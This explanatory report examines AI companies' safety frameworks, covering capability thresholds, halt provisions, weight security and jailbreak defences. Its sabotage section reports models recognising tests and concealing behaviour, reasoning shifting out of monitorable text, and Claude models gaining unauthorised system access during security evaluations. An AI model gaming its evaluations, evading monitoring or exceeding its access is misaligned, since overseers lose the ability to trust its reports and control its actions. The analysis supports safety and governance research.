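# What AI safety frameworks imply when the safeguards they require cannot be built

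## How capability-threshold frameworks work and the case they leave open

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for dealing with dangerous abilities that its AI models may acquire. The company describes an ability, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, and promises certain protections for any model that has it. It also promises to hold the model back, or to stop training it, until those protections are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in late 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies.

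In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the higher of the company's two danger levels for hacking. OpenAI's rule for that level was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but its framework did not specify any. It is unclear what a developer should do under such a rule if nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards, or if no company can build them alone.

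### Weights, evaluations and thresholds

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training adjusts a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, outside the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. In its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that such retraining would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Developers therefore plan for theft as well as misuse, which requires securing the weights and controlling what users can get out of the model. Some also plan for misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions.

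A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For weapons, the ideal test would be to give amateurs a laboratory and the model, and see whether they succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, but Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes some substitutes. Researchers can give volunteers comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat channel, to learn where advice helps most. Most often they just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. This is quick and cheap, but answering questions is much easier than advising a real weapons project. A model that fails is therefore probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

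A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger protections. In Karnofsky's example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The framework then applies the threshold in four steps.

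1. The developer tests the model, during training as well as afterwards. Anthropic undertook in 2023 to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and every three months besides.
2. It decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. This finding, the threshold determination, takes judgement, because the tests are only stand-ins for the real danger. Anthropic set its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute.
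3. If the model has crossed, the developer applies the required safeguards. In Karnofsky's example it may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the weapons advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights.
4. If it cannot do this, it halts. Karnofsky's version is strict: no deployment, and not even storage, until the safeguards exist.

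A developer that is not allowed even to store a dangerous model has to stop before it makes one, so Karnofsky expected the pause to begin at the first warning signs. Anthropic also planned for discovering that a model had already passed the next threshold. The company would immediately lock down the weights, and a group including its chief executive and head of security would decide whether to delete them.

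The biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) resembles Karnofsky's. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong security, and strong protections against misuse before any outside release. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it could help an expert devise a new agent as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without a human. OpenAI listed no protections for that level, only a halt and a promise to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness.

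### Where the rule came from

Much of the design came from Paul Christiano and others at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. Anthropic adopted its policy on 19 September 2023, with advice from the group. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained that people who feared AI and wanted a moratorium could support the rule, as could people who thought such worries premature, because development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. METR still expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not mean them to replace regulation.

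In October 2023 the UK government, preparing to host an international summit on AI safety, collected these ideas under the name "responsible capability scaling". Its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* listed seven practices, including preparing to pause if a model reached a risk threshold without the agreed protections. Developers could prepare by, for example, warning customers that they might lose access. The practices were options for developers to choose from, and none was binding. *Emerging Processes* also acknowledged that some of the measures might "ultimately prove technically infeasible".

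In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu, made the broadest promise by signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework and set thresholds beyond which risk would be intolerable. If no mitigation could keep the risk below a threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

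Read literally, that rules out any model whose required safeguards cannot be built. But the signatories were to set their own thresholds, with input from governments and others, and they reserved the right to change their approaches as long as they explained the changes publicly. The commitments were voluntary. They included no test for when a developer that had stopped could resume, and no provision for what happens if one signatory stops and a rival continues.

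### The assumption that safeguards arrive in time

The rule ordinarily depends on safeguards being ready at about the time a model needs them. In Karnofsky's account, the developer forecasts when a dangerous ability will appear, then hires and funds its safety teams to finish by that date. On this view, the threat of a halt serves mainly as a deadline. Anthropic went further and left some of the safeguards to be defined later. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections, and in 2023 specified only the levels it expected to need soon. It planned to define the fourth level by the time it trained models at the third, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

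This has worked at least once. The third level, ASL-3, deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of attackers with modest resources. Anthropic built classifiers, smaller programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and put all the protections into effect in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported, in its account of the policy's first two and a half years, that it had done so alone and at reasonable cost.

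One success on a comparatively tractable problem is limited evidence about harder ones, and the early-warning margin helps less than it seems to. Anthropic measured the margin in computing power, so a company that scales up faster gets through it sooner, but research on a missing safeguard does not necessarily speed up too. The margin was also hard to establish. In an October 2024 review, posted on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide the sixfold gap, and that its methods could not predict such gaps with confidence.

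METR anticipated a harder case, in which a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so hasten that danger. Adequate protection might then require advances in basic science that would take a long and unpredictable time. METR wrote that a policy "might commit to an indefinite pause" in those circumstances, but left open whether any company would keep to one.

### Five responses

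A developer that reaches a threshold without the required safeguards has roughly five courses open to it.

- It can hold the pause for as long as the safeguards are missing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, puts the case for this in one line: nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate, so AI companies should pause development.
- It can avoid the determination, by finding that the model has not crossed the threshold or by leaving the question unsettled. This need not be dishonest. Under its 2023 policy Anthropic could decide after a pause that a test had been too conservative, write a new one and resume.
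- It can lower the standard. The usual ground is that rivals already offer equally dangerous models, so that one more adds little. The developer then counts only its marginal risk, what its model adds to the danger from everyone else's, and sets aside the absolute risk, all the danger its own model poses. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small additions, each acceptable alone, amount to a large one.
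- It can rewrite the framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026, before reaching its higher levels, and Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported OpenAI doing the same as its models approached or reached the Critical level.
- It can hand the decision to government, by asking the state to set a rule for every developer or to help build what no company can.

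Only pausing keeps the commitment as first made, but developers can combine the other options in more or less defensible ways. METR's original proposal included a clause allowing a company to continue development if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted every other means of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, and keep pressing governments for limits on all developers, itself included. This still lowers the standard, but it is much more candid than quietly changing a test.

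### Four meanings of "unachievable"

The appropriate response depends on why the safeguards are missing. Words such as "infeasible" can describe at least four situations, and a pause has a different effect in each.

Sometimes nobody has invented the safeguard. In 2023, Anthropic did not know which protections its fourth level should require, and guessed that the security alone would need new research and several years of planning. A pause can help in this case if somebody does the research in the meantime and that work does not depend on the more capable model the developer has agreed not to build.

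In other cases a safeguard could conceivably be built, but not by one company alone. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the strongest protections in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers it currently impossible to secure systems against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and thinks doing so will likely require help from national security agencies. A developer that stops alone for this reason could wait indefinitely, because pausing doesn't produce the help it lacks. Of the five responses, only going to government addresses this obstacle. The two situations can overlap. Weight security, for example, requires both techniques that don't exist and resources that one company lacks.

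Impossibility in principle is a much stronger claim, and the clearest examples are narrow. One is the open release of a dangerous model's weights. Users can remove the protections and the developer cannot recall the copies, so Anthropic warned in 2023 that such a release might never pass its safety tests. The developer can still keep the weights private and distribute the model in other ways. Another example is proof that a model is harmless. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability, so a framework that demanded such proof would stop everything permanently. The case that safeguards in general are impossible is weaker. Even for models that might cause human extinction, METR described the protections as extraordinarily hard and very far off, but did not call them impossible.

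Finally, a safeguard may work without anyone being able to show that it does. Developers increasingly speak of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2023 Anthropic considered affirmative evidence of a model's safety "generally not possible today", and noted that a misaligned model might recognise a test and hide what it could do. A developer with this problem needs better measurement rather than more research on safeguards, and its tests have to keep up with its models, which they have not always done. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were too weak to show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before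 such studies finish.

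## Required safeguards that may be out of reach

Safety frameworks mostly require safeguards to keep attackers from stealing a model's weights, to stop users from getting dangerous help, and to show that the model will not sabotage its developer. Developers have made much more progress on some of these than on others. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July helps in judging how far they still have to go, because it sets out both what the company plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

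### Securing the weights

Anthropic and others describe the security of model weights using a scale from RAND (2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
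- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

SL2 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, applied everywhere. SL3 assumes the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. Only a few people may use the weights, they must do so through software that makes copying difficult, and an intruder has to get past two independent layers of defence.

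RAND's SL4 does not rely on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most sensitive points. It requires special hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so a low enough limit would make stealing a copy very slow. SL4 also requires confidential computing, in which processors protect the weights while the model is running. In mid-2024 this technique was promising but not ready for production. SL4 has four layers of defence, and the security team can refuse to compromise when other departments object. SL4 makes work slower and less convenient, and the experts disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures were worth it.

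SL5 requires eight layers of security. The weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving customers, and nobody may visit the place where they are stored unsupervised. The developer makes its own software and hardware or buys from an extremely reliable source. Security takes priority over keeping the product running, so engineers could not plug in an outside device even to fix a serious fault. These requirements are awkward for a company that sells access to its models over the internet, and RAND thought running a commercial model at SL5 would take more research and development.

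In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought a company was unlikely to achieve it alone, even though RAND had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or might not be feasible. SL5 still mainly requires engineering, buildings, trustworthy suppliers and experience of the attackers, and governments have more of some of these than companies do. The main difficulty is therefore that one developer cannot build SL5 alone, although some of the components also don't exist yet.

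Not all of RAND's experts would have accepted that description. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could be much of an obstacle to the most capable states. If the latter are right, SL5 is impossible in principle, and a framework that required it would amount to a permanent ban. RAND's definition is more modest, since it must only be plausible that an SL5 system would stop most of those states' operations.

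In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a plan for reaching SL5, written by people who had worked on RAND's scale. They judged that the United States would still be years away from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if national security required it tomorrow. No existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such attackers. They proposed that the government first build small prototypes that could run finished models but not train them, and then full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The prototypes could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training, as might happen when a developer reaches a threshold unexpectedly.

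The same plan explains why companies are unlikely to build all this unprompted. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts the US government's standard catalogue of security controls to AI data centres and sets out 43 controls intended to achieve SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first edition concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because these need years of planning. The standard is progress on the design, but it provides no protection until developers implement it. Even if the work keeps to schedule, a developer that needed SL5 in late 2026 would still wait more than a year, and possibly three.

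Companies do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. Anthropic's actions offer some indirect support for this guess. In May 2025 it narrowed the security requirement of its third safety level to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for states. By April 2026 it had also launched "moonshot" research projects to explore unconventional ways to protect against the best-resourced attackers. These projects may not produce a working safeguard.

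Even if a developer secured its model's weights perfectly, a rival that obtained its methods and had enough computing power could train a similar model with the same dangerous ability. Methods are also harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways in which they could leak, and notes that some insights fit into a brief conversation.

### Resisting misuse by well-resourced attackers

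The simplest safeguard against misuse is training a model to refuse. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that make a model give the help it was supposed to withhold. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for its third safety level therefore combined four defences against attackers with modest resources. The company would vet users who needed looser restrictions and run classifiers while the model was answering. Slower, more thorough monitors would look for anything the classifiers missed, and staff would patch new jailbreaks quickly.

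The next standard is much higher. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred people in the world. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model be able to make a strong argument that even this team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

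A company can measure progress towards preventing jailbreaks by paying people to attack the system and recording how long they take, how often they succeed and how much useful information they get. But the results depend on who attacked and what they tried. Nobody can search every possible prompt, and an attacker needs only one method that works. If skilled testers fail for a thousand hours, jailbreaks are probably hard to find, but somebody with ten thousand hours or a new technique may still find one. Well-funded attackers can also practise on other models, and they have no reason to report a success.

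Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. Meeting this target would be a considerable achievement, but it would not show whether the safeguards could withstand a weapons programme, because the target only compares one group of testers with another.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) suggests that even existing protections are weak, saying that defences against jailbreaks "tend to crumple within days or minutes" of a model's release. This is a fair warning about claims of perfect robustness, but Anthropic's recommendation doesn't require perfection. A developer has to show that attackers cannot get around the protections reliably and for long, and fast detection counts towards that. A jailbreak that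 yields a fragment of advice and stops working the next day need not mean that the safeguard has failed.

The obstacle here is mostly proving that the safeguards work. Protections good enough to stop well-resourced attackers might already exist without a developer being able to show it. Attackers' methods also keep changing, so evidence that is adequate one year may not be adequate the next. How much evidence is enough is therefore a matter of judgement, which gives a developer under commercial pressure some room to accept too little.

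The recommendations for the most advanced models also cover misuse from inside the company. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products, so Anthropic recommends controls that would restrain even an employee with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. There is no obvious scientific barrier to such controls, but the people who run a company would have to accept limits they cannot remove themselves.

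### Showing that a model will not sabotage its developer

Developers increasingly use AI systems to write code, run experiments and evaluate other models. A misaligned model doing this work could corrupt the training of its successor or falsify the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage.

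The safety argument can be simple at first, because a weak model could not carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. As models improve, the developer has to rely more on restricting what they can reach, on monitoring them, and on evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. A capable model may find ways around monitoring, which makes the evidence about its tendencies more important, but that evidence becomes less reliable when a model can recognise a test.

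Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, had a seemingly perfect score of 0 percent on the company's misalignment tests. But Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had often realised it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers then found a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) that was associated with recognising tests, and they subtracted it while the model ran. The misalignment score rose to 8 percent, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on LessWrong.

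The corrected figure is more believable but may still be wrong, because the intervention may not have removed all of the model's awareness and may have changed its behaviour in other ways. The experiment does show that the first score was unreliable.

Passing a test is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would be less likely to pass. Suppose a well-aligned model passes a test 99 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass is good evidence of alignment. But if the misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well during it, it may also pass 99 percent of the time. In that case, neither the result nor more tests of the same kind would help tell the two models apart.

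One response is to make tests more realistic, and another is to examine the model's internal activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two models. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

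That result is encouraging because it recovers information that ordinary testing would miss. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so a fluent description could still be misleading. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

Researchers once hoped for a complete account of how a neural network works that would show whether it was safe. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had largely moved away from that aim, towards work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that developers may be losing their easiest source of evidence. They currently learn a good deal by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.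 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tools that read activations could make up for some of the loss. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, changing a model's behaviour in some situations but not others. A developer therefore has trouble both producing the safeguard and checking it.

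Incidents from summer 2026 provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a fourth reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic attributed them to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, so the incidents show that a developer can know about a flaw and still not have fixed it. They don't show how the released products behave, because the testers had intentionally switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

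Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones. The main difficulty with current models is proving that they are safe, while the methods needed to make much more capable models safe may not have been invented yet. Anthropic also warns that models that automate research may produce much of the analysis in their own risk assessments. It recommends that developers then consider whether the models have manipulated the key evidence.

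### Anthropic's plans beside its recommendations

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry because it thinks its ability to follow the recommendations depends on what its competitors do. The table below condenses the two lists and adds the company's statements about its prospects.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer | Anthropic's stated expectation |
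|---|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to meet the recommendation, without a guarantee |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections of at least the current strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security around SL4 | None stated |
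| Ability and opportunity for high-stakes sabotage | Report on models' abilities and tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that models will not commit such sabotage | Expects to meet the recommendation, without a guarantee |
| Automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it | Security research, comprehensive logging, alignment assessments, better internal testing and external review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with security around SL4 | Expects to lead the industry, without a guarantee |

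Anthropic gives a different reason for each of its three refusals to guarantee safety. For known weapons, the reason is that attackers continually adapt. For sabotage, it is that models may increasingly "detect and manipulate testing". For automated research, Anthropic writes that it cannot "unilaterally" guarantee the safety of such advanced AI. All three passages were in the February 2026 version of the policy, so the company had these doubts from the start of its new approach rather than adding them after a particular failure.

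For the novel weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections it designed for attackers with modest resources, but it recommends that the industry prepare for well-funded teams. It doesn't say that it expects to close that gap, though it gives some indication of how well it expects to do on the other three thresholds.

Anthropic's security goal for automated research is also in tension with the security level it suggests. Anthropic wants protection even from users backed by the most capable states, but suggests that SL4 would probably be enough. Under RAND's definition, an SL4 system can stop most of those states' standard operations, but stopping their top-priority operations requires SL5. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for top priority. The recommendation makes more sense if the most dangerous states have joined a credible safety regime, because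 Anthropic would then no longer count them as threats to one another's weights. An agreement between governments would partly replace technical security, so developers would need less of it.

### Do frameworks assume that safeguards will exist?

Collman and his co-authors object to the whole approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, published their essay, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none estimated the chance that adequate safeguards would be unavailable. They wrote that the companies had made "questionable assumptions about their ability to conjure working safeguards" within months or years.

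Collman and colleagues contrast this with older industries. NASA, for example, often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues want AI developers to estimate the total risk they are creating, how reliable their safeguards are, and how much risk they would accept with those safeguards in place. Rough guesses would be enough, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for a different decision from a 0.2 percent chance. They do not expect engineers to find adequate protections against a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

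OpenAI's experience with Astra supports part of the criticism, since the company had evidence that a model might be Critical before its framework specified any safeguards for such models. The essay is less convincing as a general prediction, because developers have sometimes built safeguards about as quickly as they needed to. The best example is Anthropic's third level of protections. The company took it from published plans to full use in about seven months and now treats it as the minimum for its own models.

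Research on alignment may speed up as well. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on 10 categories of failure, including privacy violations. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and tested them on models. It found changes that improved the benchmark scores in all 10 categories without reducing the models' other abilities. If AI systems can do this reliably, safety research need not advance at a human pace, and AI progress could help supply the safeguards it makes necessary.

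Both examples, though, concern problems that researchers can observe. Jailbreaks produce visible results, and benchmarks give a score that an automated researcher can try to improve. But Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and a better score is less reassuring if the model detects that it is being tested. Faster research also would not produce a secure government data centre or lead competitors to accept the same rules.

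Past successes therefore justify more optimism about protections against ordinary misuse than about SL5 or evidence of alignment. They also give developers some of the information they would need to make the estimates that Collman and his colleagues want. Anthropic, for instance, currently lists the measures it will take without estimating its chances of success. It could publish how likely it thinks it is to meet the novel-weapons recommendation by the time a model crosses that threshold.

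## What the frameworks say must stop

When a model crosses a capability threshold and the required safeguards are missing, the halt provision may require the developer to stop releasing the model to customers, using it internally, or developing it further, which includes training. A halt on release alone is fairly mild, because the company keeps the model and can continue improving it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting release, and eight included conditions for halting development. But the passages METR quotes vary considerably in how firmly they bind the company.

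### Anthropic before 2026

Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the company would pause training or delay release if its models became more powerful faster than it could put the matching protections in place.

By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified what the company would do if it could not immediately provide the protections a model needed at the third safety level. It would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance but were faster or simpler, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve these measures. If the interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one instead. If the missing protection was security, it would delete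 the weights.

Anthropic also promised that if it could not secure a model's weights, it would not train other models that were as capable. If a model in training reached that level, the company would pause training until it had implemented the security standard and "established it is sufficient for the model".

This provision was demanding because it covered future models as well as the one that had caused the problem. Its main limitation is that it deals with the third level, whose protections Anthropic had already designed and put into effect that month, so it was a promise about safeguards the company knew how to build. The pause in training also depended only on security, so weak defences against jailbreaks would have stopped a release but not a training run. Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3 in February 2026.

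### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, first without safeguards and then with them. It would release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. A model rated critical without safeguards could therefore stay in development if safeguards brought its rating down to high.

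OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that such a model would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. The halt did not rule out "safety-enhancing development", and the company promised to focus on solving the safety problem. It called pausing "the last resort", though potentially necessary.

The version of April 2025 is shorter on this point. It has three Critical thresholds, and for each of them OpenAI gives practically the same instruction: "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Besides the biological threshold, these are:

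- **Cybersecurity.** With suitable tools, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.
- **AI self-improvement.** The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

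OpenAI changed both the halt and what triggers it. The cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach, because a model no longer has to find security flaws "across all software projects", as it did in 2023. The self-improvement threshold became harder to reach. In 2023 it was enough for a model to do AI research fully autonomously, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Under the 2025 test of speed, a halt would begin only after several months of very fast progress, which OpenAI warns could overwhelm its oversight. The superhuman researcher test is meant to give earlier warning, but it can do so only if somebody recognises that the model has passed it.

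### "Until we have specified safeguards"

Specifying a safeguard is much easier than building it. RAND described SL5 in 2024, and there is still no public sign that any company has achieved it. If OpenAI wrote a Critical standard that required SL5, it would meet the literal condition for ending the halt, whether or not it had achieved SL5.

Elsewhere the framework is stricter. OpenAI requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development. The most sensible reading is that the halt lasts until the company knows which safeguards it needs to build, and that development may then continue only with those safeguards in place. However, OpenAI does not set out this order, and its leadership can accept whatever risk remains.

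The wording is therefore strongest when nobody has invented the safeguard, because a company cannot specify something it does not know how to design. It is weaker when the safeguard is well understood but no company can build it alone, because then only the separate requirement for adequate safeguards would keep development from resuming.

It is also unclear what the Critical standard would be. The framework has an appendix on the High standard, which warns that many of the techniques need more research, but no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls even the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

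The update was late. Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered initial guidelines for the safety documentation that should come before further reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour. The company was still working on a framework to turn these guidelines into fixed practice.

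OpenAI also writes the standard it has to meet. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews changes to the framework and recommends whether to adopt them. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, which is a real check if the directors will use it. But nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is high enough or that a model meets it. So a developer that has halted work on a valuable model decides what would allow it to resume.

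"Further development" could mean either work on the model that crossed the threshold or work on any model of similar ability. OpenAI's framework no longer exempts safety work, so a strict reader might conclude that the company could not even train the model to behave better. The relevant section's heading refers to safeguards before "internal use and further development", but the text beneath it discusses only development. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings applies to major deployments, so under the framework it could halt an unreleased model without telling the public, though it did disclose the finding in Astra's case.

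OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. Its highest cybersecurity tier has the same definition as the Critical threshold, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve continued development and internal use.

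The difference could matter legally because California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that law, but the company's clearest promise to stop development is in the other document, which it also still uses.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, contains no explicit promise to halt. It sets conditions under which a model that has reached a threshold is acceptable for "further development or deployment". For models that could help attackers, one condition is that protections against misuse reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google applies this condition only to external release and expressly exempts internal use and further development.

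The other condition is security. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, but a model can also qualify if "we otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

The rules for models that accelerate or automate AI research are somewhat stricter, because protections must also be in place before high-risk internal use, though again not before further development. Suppose Google trained a model that could fully replace any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. The framework recommends security at around SL4, which few companies, if any, have reached. Google could still continue if it judged a lower level adequate.

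Google says a model is acceptable for further development if it meets the conditions, but does not say that development must stop if the model fails them. Google is more definite about release, saying that external deployment takes place only after the responsible governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable.

Version 3.1 is a little firmer in one respect, because Google has removed the words "for example", which introduced the conditions in version 3.0 as METR quotes it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the update an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

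Meta used to have one of the plainest provisions. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta promised that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". To reach that threshold, a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Meta would pause development while it investigated whether other barriers to that catastrophe remained. If it found one, it would add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, so a pause could end with Meta reclassifying the model. Otherwise, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate mitigations.

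Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April and described it as more rigorous. The new framework changed the instruction for critical models from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". Some of its requirements are tougher, even though this change looks like a retreat. A model now counts as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, even if Meta never releases it. Before work continues, Meta must have defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, whereas previously it only had to identify them.

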